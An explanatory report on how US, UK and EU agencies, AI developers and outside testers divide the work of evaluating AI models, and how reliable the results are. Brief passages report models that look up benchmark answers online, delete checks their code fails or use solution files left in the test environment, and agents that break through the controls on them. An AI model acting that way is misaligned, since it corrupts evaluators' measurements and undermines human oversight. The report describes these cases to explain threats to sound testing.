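# How governments and industry share AI evaluation work, and how reliable the results are

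## What it means to share the testing of AI systems

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Three kinds of organisation take part. Developers are the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Agencies are government bodies that commission, run or use evaluations, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States' CAISI, a testing centre whose official short name became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. Outside testers, or third-party evaluators, belong to neither group. They include METR and Apollo Research, which study risks from advanced models. All three kinds of organisation can work on the same evaluation, and how far anyone should trust the result depends on who did which part.

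### A small example

A simple test might consist of 100 multiple-choice questions on chemistry, each with four options. A program sends the questions to the model one at a time, tells it to answer with a single letter, and compares each reply with an answer key. If 72 replies match, the score is 72 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on average. The program is called the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory, limits and scoring code. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from an international network of government institutes, calls each question a test item and one attempt at it a trial.

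Small choices in the harness can change the score. For example, if the model writes "The answer is B" and the scoring code accepts only the bare letter, a correct answer counts as wrong and the score understates the model's ability in chemistry. Essays and laboratory plans have no simple answer key, so testers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers against a marking scheme. NAAIMES advises testers to check the judge's marks against human marks on a sample.

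The score of 72 is also only an estimate. If the 100 questions are a sample from a much larger pool of possible chemistry questions, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100), about 4.5 percentage points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 63 to 81. A second model that scores 76 may well be no better. Asking every question five times would average out the randomness in the model's replies but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The US measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fitted a more elaborate statistical model to the results of 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks (standard question sets). It reported that in many cases this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

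### Seven stages of the work

In January 2026 CAISI, part of NIST, published a draft guide to automated testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. That division suits technical staff inside one organisation. When several organisations share the work, it also matters who gives the tester access to the model and who acts on the score. A finer division has seven stages, and any of the three parties can be responsible for any stage.

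| Stage | An agency | A developer | An outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | asks whether models could help someone make a chemical weapon | asks whether its new model is ready for release | asks what a client or funder needs to know |
| Building the test | writes questions from its own data | writes questions in-house | writes a question set and publishes or licenses it |
| Giving access | hosts a model that anyone can download | opens its own model to others, or declines to | hosts a model that anyone can download |
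| Running the test | sends the questions from its own computers | tests its model before release | tests under contract or on its own account |
| Grading | keeps the answer key and marks the replies | marks its own model's replies | supplies expert graders or a judge model |
| Publishing | issues a government report | prints the score alongside the release | posts its findings, if its contract allows |
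| Deciding what follows | restricts, approves or buys the system | releases, delays or adds safeguards | grants or refuses a certificate |

Real arrangements combine features from more than one column. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, described a programme in which NIST grades models on data that it alone supplies. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the models do not see these data beforehand. This makes the programme a held-out test, in which the tester keeps the questions from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. By contrast, the company Scale AI, an outside tester, built and published the chemistry benchmark DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies determine the risks of models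 in chemistry.

In car safety, by contrast, one agency carries out nearly every stage. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the data, shares them with the public and sets national standards, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It can do this partly because anyone can buy a car. Most leading AI models run only on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can close the third stage to everyone else. Open-weight models are the exception, because the developer releases their numerical parameters for download. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's assessment of one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

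At the last stage, one score can inform several decisions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), citing earlier work by Burden and colleagues, notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy. Firms that adopt AI use them to judge whether a system can automate particular tasks. A test that is good enough for deciding whether to automate a task may be far too weak for deciding whether a system is safe.

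### Repeatability, reproducibility and independence

Measurement science has long distinguished two kinds of agreement between results, repeatability and reproducibility. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary, lists the conditions for repeatability in *repeatability condition of measurement*: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeated measurements over a short time. The conditions for reproducibility include different locations, operators and measuring systems, and the systems may use different procedures. JCGM's *measurement reproducibility* defines reproducibility as the precision of measurements under those conditions.

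In AI testing, repeatability is how closely results agree when the same team repeats the same test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different teams run the same test on the same model. The teams are the operators, and the measuring system is roughly the question set, the harness and any judge model. JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which stayed the same. This matters a good deal for language models because two teams that believe they ran the same test may have used different prompts, hosting companies or versions of the model.

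A result can be reproducible and still wrong. Suppose the 100 chemistry questions have been online for two years, and the model was trained on them and their answers. Three institutes run the test and get 94, 95 and 95. The scores agree, but they measure how well the model remembers these questions and overstate its knowledge of chemistry. Shortcuts have the same effect. NAAIMES gives examples of models that search for benchmark answers online, remove checks that their code fails, or find solution files left in the testing environment. Every team that leaves the same file in the environment will get the same inflated score.

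An independent result can also be impossible to reproduce. Imagine a university group that has its own money, writes its own questions and rents access to a model through a hosting company. It reports a score of 64 per cent. A second group uses the same questions with another host and reports 71. NAAIMES warns that different hosts may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them has compressed it to save computing power. Answers also vary even when the tester sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, because the host processes requests in batches. If the first group kept no record of the host, model version and settings, nobody can find out why the scores differ. NAAIMES proposes keeping the full logs, the version of the code and every setting, which is probably the right remedy.

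Two competent teams may also get different scores because they prompt the model differently. A tester who wants to know the most that a model can do will adjust the prompts until it performs well, which evaluators call capability elicitation. To keep testers from tuning prompts on the same questions they score, NAAIMES suggests as a rule of thumb that they use 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and keep 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. In the chemistry example, which has only 100 questions, keeping 25 for the final score doubles the standard error to about 9 points.

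Secrecy creates a second conflict. Keeping test questions secret protects a test from contamination, but a team that cannot see the questions cannot rerun the test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a compromise proposed by Canada's AI safety institute. Testers should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details that would aid misuse or spoil the test. Outsiders could then check the reasoning but would have to take part of the measurement on trust, which makes the testers' independence more important.

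Independence is the tester's freedom from those who have a stake in the result. It breaks down into four questions:

- Who selects and pays the tester?
- Who controls access to the model?
- Who chooses the test?
- Who decides on publication?

An evaluator can be independent of the developer in some respects but not others. A developer might hire a firm, give it a week's access to an unreleased model and let it choose the test questions, but keep the right to approve the report. The firm is then independent only in its choice of questions. An agency that takes no money from companies has more financial independence, but it still needs the developer's permission to access a closed model.

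Governments have stakes in national industry and in elections, so public funding does not guarantee impartial testing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It described critics who feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, while others expected that closeness to the president would bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, and both could be right.

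Good practice can also make a tester's results depend on the developer's in a subtler way. NAAIMES tells testers to compare early results with the developer's reported scores, or with other published ones, and to investigate large gaps, because a gap may mean that the host is serving a degraded copy of the model. But a tester who looks hard for errors only when the scores differ will tend to fix errors that cause a gap and miss errors that hide one, so a score that matches the developer's after such a check is weaker confirmation than it looks.

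### Consortium, bilateral testing agreement and outside tester

Organisations share this work in several ways. A consortium is a standing group of agencies, companies and other organisations that work on evaluation under common terms. The main example is the NIST AI Consortium, whose members each sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the US legal form for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation. NIST expects members to contribute expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure or meeting space. A bilateral testing agreement is between one agency and one developer, and gives the agency access to models. An outside tester is an organisation that may work under a contract with a developer, a contract with an agency, or no contract.

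The membership of NIST's AI consortium is a poor guide to who tests what. The list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, METR, Apollo Research and Scale AI, along with banks, universities, a seed company and the New York Public Library. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) points out that CAISI evaluates frontier models (the most capable ones of their time). The consortium's six task groups work on methods, draft standards, documentation templates and similar matters. NIST accepts technically capable applicants in the order in which they apply, so membership is not a mark of quality either. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders can hardly judge what it has achieved.

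### How the institutions arose

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England. The US consortium began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. One of its first members, the software trade association BSA, said in a statement that NIST published that it was joining "more than 200" others. Membership later passed 280, but the October 2026 list has only about 190 entries, possibly because existing members had to sign an amendment when NIST changed the consortium's purpose.

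On 21 November 2024, bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its *Mission statement* (2024), the members promised a new phase of cooperation on AI safety. They have since tested models jointly, and in July 2026 they completed the guide for outside testers.

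Several of these bodies then dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though its main role stayed largely the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the British institute as coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed its consortium the NIST AI Consortium and widened its aims to include innovation and adoption.

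The latest change came about because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre's subject matter is the same as before, because the order gives the new term the legal definition of artificial intelligence, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes. Researchers use "superintelligence" differently, for machines that surpass people at everything.

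### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence on how well this division of labour works comes in several forms. The texts of agreements, laws and company pledges show who has which rights and duties, but not whether anyone has acted on them. Joint exercises, in which several institutes run the same test on the same model, come closest to a reproducibility experiment, because the spread of their scores measures how much the result depends on the team. Separately published scores for one model are far more numerous but harder to interpret, because the questions, the harness and the model version may all differ at once, in which case a gap between scores can't be traced to a single cause.

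Pilots and budgets show how much time, staff and money a test takes, so researchers can use them to estimate how far testing could grow if later tests resemble the early ones. To study whether testers judge differently when the company under test picks and pays them, researchers can use theory to predict the incentives and a field experiment with randomly assigned auditors to measure the effect. If those auditors work in another industry, researchers still have to argue that AI testers face similar pressures. Case reports of withheld findings and broken tests show that these failures can happen and often explain how. Researchers can't use them to estimate how common the failures are, because nobody counts the tests that went well.

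## What United States federal agreements assign to agencies and companies

The US government shares AI evaluation work with companies under four main voluntary arrangements. The NIST AI Consortium works on evaluation methods. CAISI tests models under bilateral agreements with five developers, and it has a research agreement with Scale AI, which builds tests. Since June 2026, an executive order has given the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, a central role in a classified test of AI models' hacking ability.

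### The NIST AI Consortium

To join the consortium, an organisation sends NIST a letter describing its proposed role and contributions. NIST screens the application before offering a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, foreign organisations can apply but individuals cannot. An organisation legally barred from signing a CRADA may join under a different agreement if NIST allows it. Members must name everyone who contributes, even informally or briefly, and a new contributor cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment.

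NIST expected the work to resume in earnest in August 2026. It planned six task groups:

- The testing standards group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing and validating AI systems. The drafts then enter the standards process that the private sector leads.
- The annotation group helps to build a toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in a NIST programme called ARIA.
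- The measurement methods group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence.
- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
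- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting from the earlier consortium, shares approaches to measurement in those fields.

Most of this work belongs to the first two stages of an evaluation, choosing the question and building the test. A good zero draft could influence many later tests, but writing one does not involve scoring a model. NIST states that it "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Any government test of a member's models takes place under a separate agreement.

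The limit still allows experiments. NIST invites members to contribute models, so a task group could test a new method on one of these models to see whether the method works. The result would be evidence about the method, and the developer could not present it as a government evaluation of its product.

Members also accept limits on what they say publicly. The amended CRADA contains a fixed three-sentence text, including the sentence about commercial products, and NIST tells members to make no other public statement about the consortium. They may repost announcements on social media only if NIST is the original source, and they must send NIST drafts of opinion pieces for clearance.

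Such a rule is sensible because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a seal of approval. But it also means that outsiders will rarely hear about disagreements. If a university's experts think a draft standard is too easy on developers, they can argue the point inside the group, but they need clearance to describe the dispute in a newspaper. The published wording covers statements about the consortium, so a member such as METR can presumably still publish its own test results.

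NIST seems to have become less open about the consortium's terms. At the launch in 2024, NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent" and offered an evaluation copy of the CRADA on its website. The October 2026 version of its application page offers the CRADA template to qualifying applicants and the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes to members. Work on national security may be even less open. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), NIST alone will decide who joins any separate research groups in that field and will settle the requirements for classified work after the consortium has started.

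### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI's bilateral testing agreements began in 2024 with memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda established a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They also provided for joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks.

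Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with their own agreements on 5 May 2026. CAISI said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. Neither NIST nor Axios said which terms had changed.

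Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a released model refuse dangerous requests. With these versions, testers can measure much more directly what information an attacker could get from the model after finding a way around the safeguards. If a released model refuses 95 of 100 questions about chemical weapons, the tester learns that the safeguards work on those questions but very little about what information the model could provide without them.

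Customers and university researchers do not normally get the version without safeguards, so they cannot rerun CAISI's test on the same model. If they test the released version and get a much lower score, both scores may be correct because the tests used different versions.

Evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on national security concerns about AI. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. For example, a weapons laboratory could use secret data to write questions and mark the answers. Such a test may be far more realistic than one a company could build, but only people with security clearance could check the questions or the marking.

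The announcement leaves most of the questions about independence open. The developer controls access to its model. Beyond that, NIST did not state in the announcement:

- how long before release a developer hands over a model, or whether it has to hand over every major model;
- who chooses the tests;
- whether the developer sees or comments on the report before it is final;
- who decides on publication.

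The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency on testing or include all frontier AI companies. The agreements of May 2026 covered more companies, but NIST announced no accompanying duty to publish. The Associated Press reported that CAISI has since stopped publishing its research.

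CAISI also has a second job that may conflict with its testing. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, joint research and good practice, so it must judge developers' models while keeping those developers willing to submit more. Under a voluntary agreement, a company that resents a harsh report could offer less access the following year. This gives CAISI an incentive to soften its findings. It does not prove that CAISI has done so, but it makes the missing terms on publication more important.

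The announcement does not give CAISI the power to delay a release. NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which leaves it largely to the developer to decide what to do about a test result. The government has other ways to act. The Congressional Research Service mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, though it did not link the suspension to a CAISI test.

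### Scale AI and the DualChem benchmark

In February 2025, CAISI and Scale AI announced a partnership under a CRADA, the same type of agreement the consortium uses, but with a single company. Scale AI said its research arm planned to develop evaluations with CAISI. Developers of any size could then test a model once with Scale and choose whether to share the results with a global network of government institutes. Scale argued that without such a service, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be costly, slow and unlikely to meet demand.

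Optional sharing is a weak point in this plan. Suppose ten developers take the same test, four of their models score above a danger threshold, and three of those four developers withhold their results. The institutes would receive seven results, only one of them worrying, and estimate the share of dangerous models at 14 per cent when it is 40. Testing more models would not remove the error, because it comes from the developers' choice of what to share. Scale could help by telling the institutes how many developers had taken the test, but it did not promise to do so in the announcement.

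DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark, appeared about 20 months later, in October 2026. Scale had originally named mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Experts put together 600 questions on topics including molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, worked with CAISI.

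Scale says existing benchmarks focus on openly harmful requests. DualChem consists of realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Sehwag gave the example of protein synthesis, which a chemist could use to try to make either a useful material or a harmful one.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. The models generally answered about 50 per cent of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. With 600 questions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points at either score, so the gap between a typical model and the best ones is unlikely to be due to which questions Scale happened to include.

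Scale also compared how severe the models and human experts judged the dual-use questions to be, and found significant variation. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Sehwag found no relationship between a question's balance of risk and benefit and whether models refused it, though she had expected more refusals when high risk was combined with low benefit, and more answers in the opposite case.

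These findings are more informative about safeguards than about danger. Sehwag said the team wanted to study "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Measuring uplift directly requires comparing people who use the model with people who do not. The results Scale gave FedScoop concern models answering questions, and a correct answer may not help a beginner in a laboratory. Refusals are also hard to score, because answering a question that has a legitimate use may be right.

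The division of labour was clearer than in CAISI's agreements with developers. The government picked the subject, and Scale built the test, ran it and announced the scores. Fenkell said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale withholds the test data, so outside teams cannot rerun the full test. But the questions are not completely secret, because Scale normally has to send them to the developer's or its partners' computers to test a closed model.

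Scale built its business on supplying training data to AI developers, and one of them, Meta, bought a 49 per cent stake in the company in June 2025. FedScoop did not name the models that Scale had tested. If they include Meta's, Scale has scored a part-owner's products alongside those of Meta's competitors and Scale's own customers. That is a conflict of interest, though not evidence of bias. CAISI could reduce the concern by rerunning a sample of the questions and checking Scale's scores.

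### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its new agreements. Section 3, which covers testing, gives the lead to the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA; and the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They must consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST.

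NIST's weak role is surprising because the Commerce Department had called CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing only a month before. The role could have been even weaker, since the administration added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult only after the May draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

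Under the order, the lead officials develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, along with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. Early access is meant in part to help these partners strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

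Trump set a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public gets it. BGR reported that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. Whether 30 days is long enough depends on the test. A fixed set of questions may take hours, while a team trying to draw out a new model's full hacking ability could use the whole month.

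The order also does not settle who runs the benchmark. Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it passes the threshold, but the order provides access only to models that are already covered. Perhaps developers will lend their models to the government, or CAISI will use the access it has under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, and what resources they would have.

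In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors. The federation wants separate assessors. The order's wording is less definite than this criticism implies. The lead officials must "determine the threshold", and "such a determination" falls to the NSA director, who consults the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, that sentence covers the threshold but not the verdict on a particular model. Developers go to "the Federal Government" for that verdict, and the order doesn't name the official who gives it.

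The federation's reading is probably right about practice, since the benchmark is classified and the NSA has the cyber expertise and cleared staff. If so, an error in the threshold would be hard to detect. For example, if the NSA set it too high, a model with serious hacking skills could fall just below it. The developer would then have no covered model to offer for the 30 days of access, and outside researchers could not examine the benchmark to find the error. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers when the agencies consider it "appropriate".

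Secrecy protects the test from contamination, keeps the hacking tasks away from criminals who might learn from them, and lets the government use knowledge of real vulnerabilities that it would never put in a public benchmark. These benefits justify hiding the tasks, but they are a much weaker reason to hide the rules under which companies and agencies work together.

Trump also specified that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Developers can choose not to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It expected participating developers to cooperate more closely with security agencies but also to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of earlier attempts to make models misbehave. It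 added that attackers could target a government store of these details.

The framework for this cooperation was due within 60 days, by 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In October the Federation of American Scientists still complained that there were no public criteria for trusted partners. The government could publish these criteria, along with each side's time limits and duties, without revealing any test questions.

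CAISI may play a larger role in practice than the order gives NIST. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. CAISI wrote them with CISA and the NSA's AI security centre, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices cover agents that take significant actions without instruction and break through the controls on them, and they include a recommendation to use independent external auditors. This cooperation suggests that CAISI and NSA staff have a working relationship, but it does not show that they test models together.

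### External auditors under the White House accord

The government has since turned to auditors hired by the companies. On 3 December 2026, administration officials met six companies that had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates the White House gave afterwards. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance, and they committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the same date.

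ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had already cited the accord in November, when it announced agreements with four outside testers. In these arrangements, the company selects the tester and grants access. CNA reported no role for CAISI in the accord's audits and no change to Executive Order 14409.

### Who holds each stage

The table compares the four federal arrangements across the seven stages of an evaluation. "Not stated" means the order or the public announcements do not assign the stage, although a contract or an unpublished document may.

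| Stage | NIST AI Consortium | CAISI's agreements with developers | Scale CRADA (DualChem) | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | NIST sets the focus areas | National security is the focus; who picks the topics is not stated | The government chose chemistry | The president chose cyber capabilities |
| Building the test | Members and NIST develop methods | Not stated | Scale, working with CAISI | Treasury, NSA and CISA lead |
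| Giving access | Members may contribute models for research | The developer, often with safeguards reduced | Not stated | The developer, for up to 30 days |
| Running the test | No evaluation of commercial products | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | Scale | Not stated |
| Grading | No grading of commercial products | Not stated | Scale reported the scores | NSA director sets the threshold; who applies it is not stated |
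| Publishing | NIST clears what members publish about the consortium | Not stated | Scale | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" |
| Deciding what follows | Standards bodies can take up the drafts | The developer may improve its product | The government, in Scale's view | The developer decides on release; no licence needed |

What happens in practice can differ greatly from what such documents describe. A reader of Scale's 2025 announcement would have expected a testing service that developers of any size could use, perhaps starting with mathematics or coding, but the first benchmark to appear was in chemistry, and Scale ran the models on it itself. The 30 days of access under the executive order could also work differently in practice. A developer might offer the full 30 days, only the last three, or a version of the model that it later changes. To find out which happened, researchers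 would need dated records of what each developer handed over, which tests the agencies ran, and what the developer changed before release.

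## Rules and pledges on outside testing in Britain, the European Union and the United States

The European Commission, unlike CAISI in the United States, can make a developer hand over a model, and it may send in experts of its choosing. Britain relies on an agency that tests models with the developers' consent. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and California has passed a voluntary scheme that starts in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside testers work in their offices, on terms that vary considerably by company and by tester.

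### Britain's in-house testing

The taxpayer-funded UK AISI employs its own researchers, who design tests and run them on leading models before and after release. In its early policy papers, the British government said the institute was not a regulator and did not certify systems as safe.

Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are not legally binding, and Parliament has not given the institute the power to demand access to unreleased models.

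The institute pays for outside expertise. In 2023 its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, worked with the London AI company Faculty, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the computer security firm Trail of Bits, and ARC Evals, which later became METR. In November 2024 the institute offered to pay outsiders for new tests of AI agents, and it also gives research grants. Outsiders help build tests, but the institute's own staff remain central to running them and interpreting the results.

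Britain's AI Safety Institute has shared its testing software more openly than its test results. Since May 2024 anyone has been able to download Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations, so other teams can use the same tools. But when the institute published results for five models that month, it identified each model by a colour instead of its name. Readers could see that a model answered expert-level chemistry questions well, but not which company had made it, so they could not try to reproduce the score.

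### The European Commission's power to test

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks). The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, but the developer may use its own staff for this.

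Article 92 gives the Commission a separate power to run its own evaluation. Its AI Office can do so when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this, and can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

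The developer therefore cannot choose the tester or veto the test. The public may still learn little, because Article 78 requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to show whether the power works.

### The Code of Practice and its exemptions

Most outside testing in Europe will probably take place under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside testers, and Meta refused to sign.

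Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models. They must also have adequate information security and agree to protect commercially sensitive information. The developer has to give them enough access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which helps to protect held-out tests.

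The code allows two exemptions from outside testing. A developer can skip the test if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full assessment. It can also skip the test if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days.

The second exemption is understandable, because few organisations can test for risks such as a model helping with biological weapons. But the developer runs the search and judges who is qualified. If it advertised for 20 days, received two applications and found both applicants' computer security too weak, it could release the model without an outside test. It would have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It would also have to justify the missing test in its report to the AI Office,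 which could dispute the explanation.

Under the code, when outside evaluators test a model, the developer includes their reports in its own report as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators control whether and how their findings are published. The code leaves the developer and the evaluators to agree on fees. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must still comply with the Act in some other way.

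### The AI Office's contractors

The Commission also needs tests of its own. In 2025 it invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots. Five covered particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- offensive hacking;
- harmful manipulation;
- wider risks to society.

The sixth lot was for software the office could use to test AI agents. Contractors for the risk lots were to help model the risks, build evaluations and monitor developments.

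The lots average about €1.5 million each. The Commission selects and pays the contractors, so they are financially independent of the developers unless they also sell them services. This resembles the division of work between the American government and Scale AI on DualChem, except that the Commission can also compel a developer to provide the model.

### Annual audits in Illinois

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, when it enacted SB 315, the AI Safety Measures Act. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. California and New York have similar safety laws but do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

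The auditor's job is to check whether the developer has followed the law, not to test the model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an annual audit of compliance with the Act and an assessment of the internal controls meant to ensure that compliance. Other law firms describe a narrower scope. DLA Piper (2026), for example, refers to compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks.

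A developer might promise in its framework to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. The auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test each time and acted on the results, but the developer might have kept its promise even if the test was too easy. Illinois partly guards against this by requiring auditors to have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and to include recommendations in their reports, according to Skadden. A competent auditor could therefore point out a weak test even if the developer had broken no rule.

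The developer selects and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the two may have no other financial ties, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These conditions rule out the crudest conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Experiments are needed to find out whether auditors can stay truthful under that pressure.

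Developers will be legally required to give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they have published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It is less clear whether an auditor could insist on running its own tests on an unreleased model. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to an overview by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

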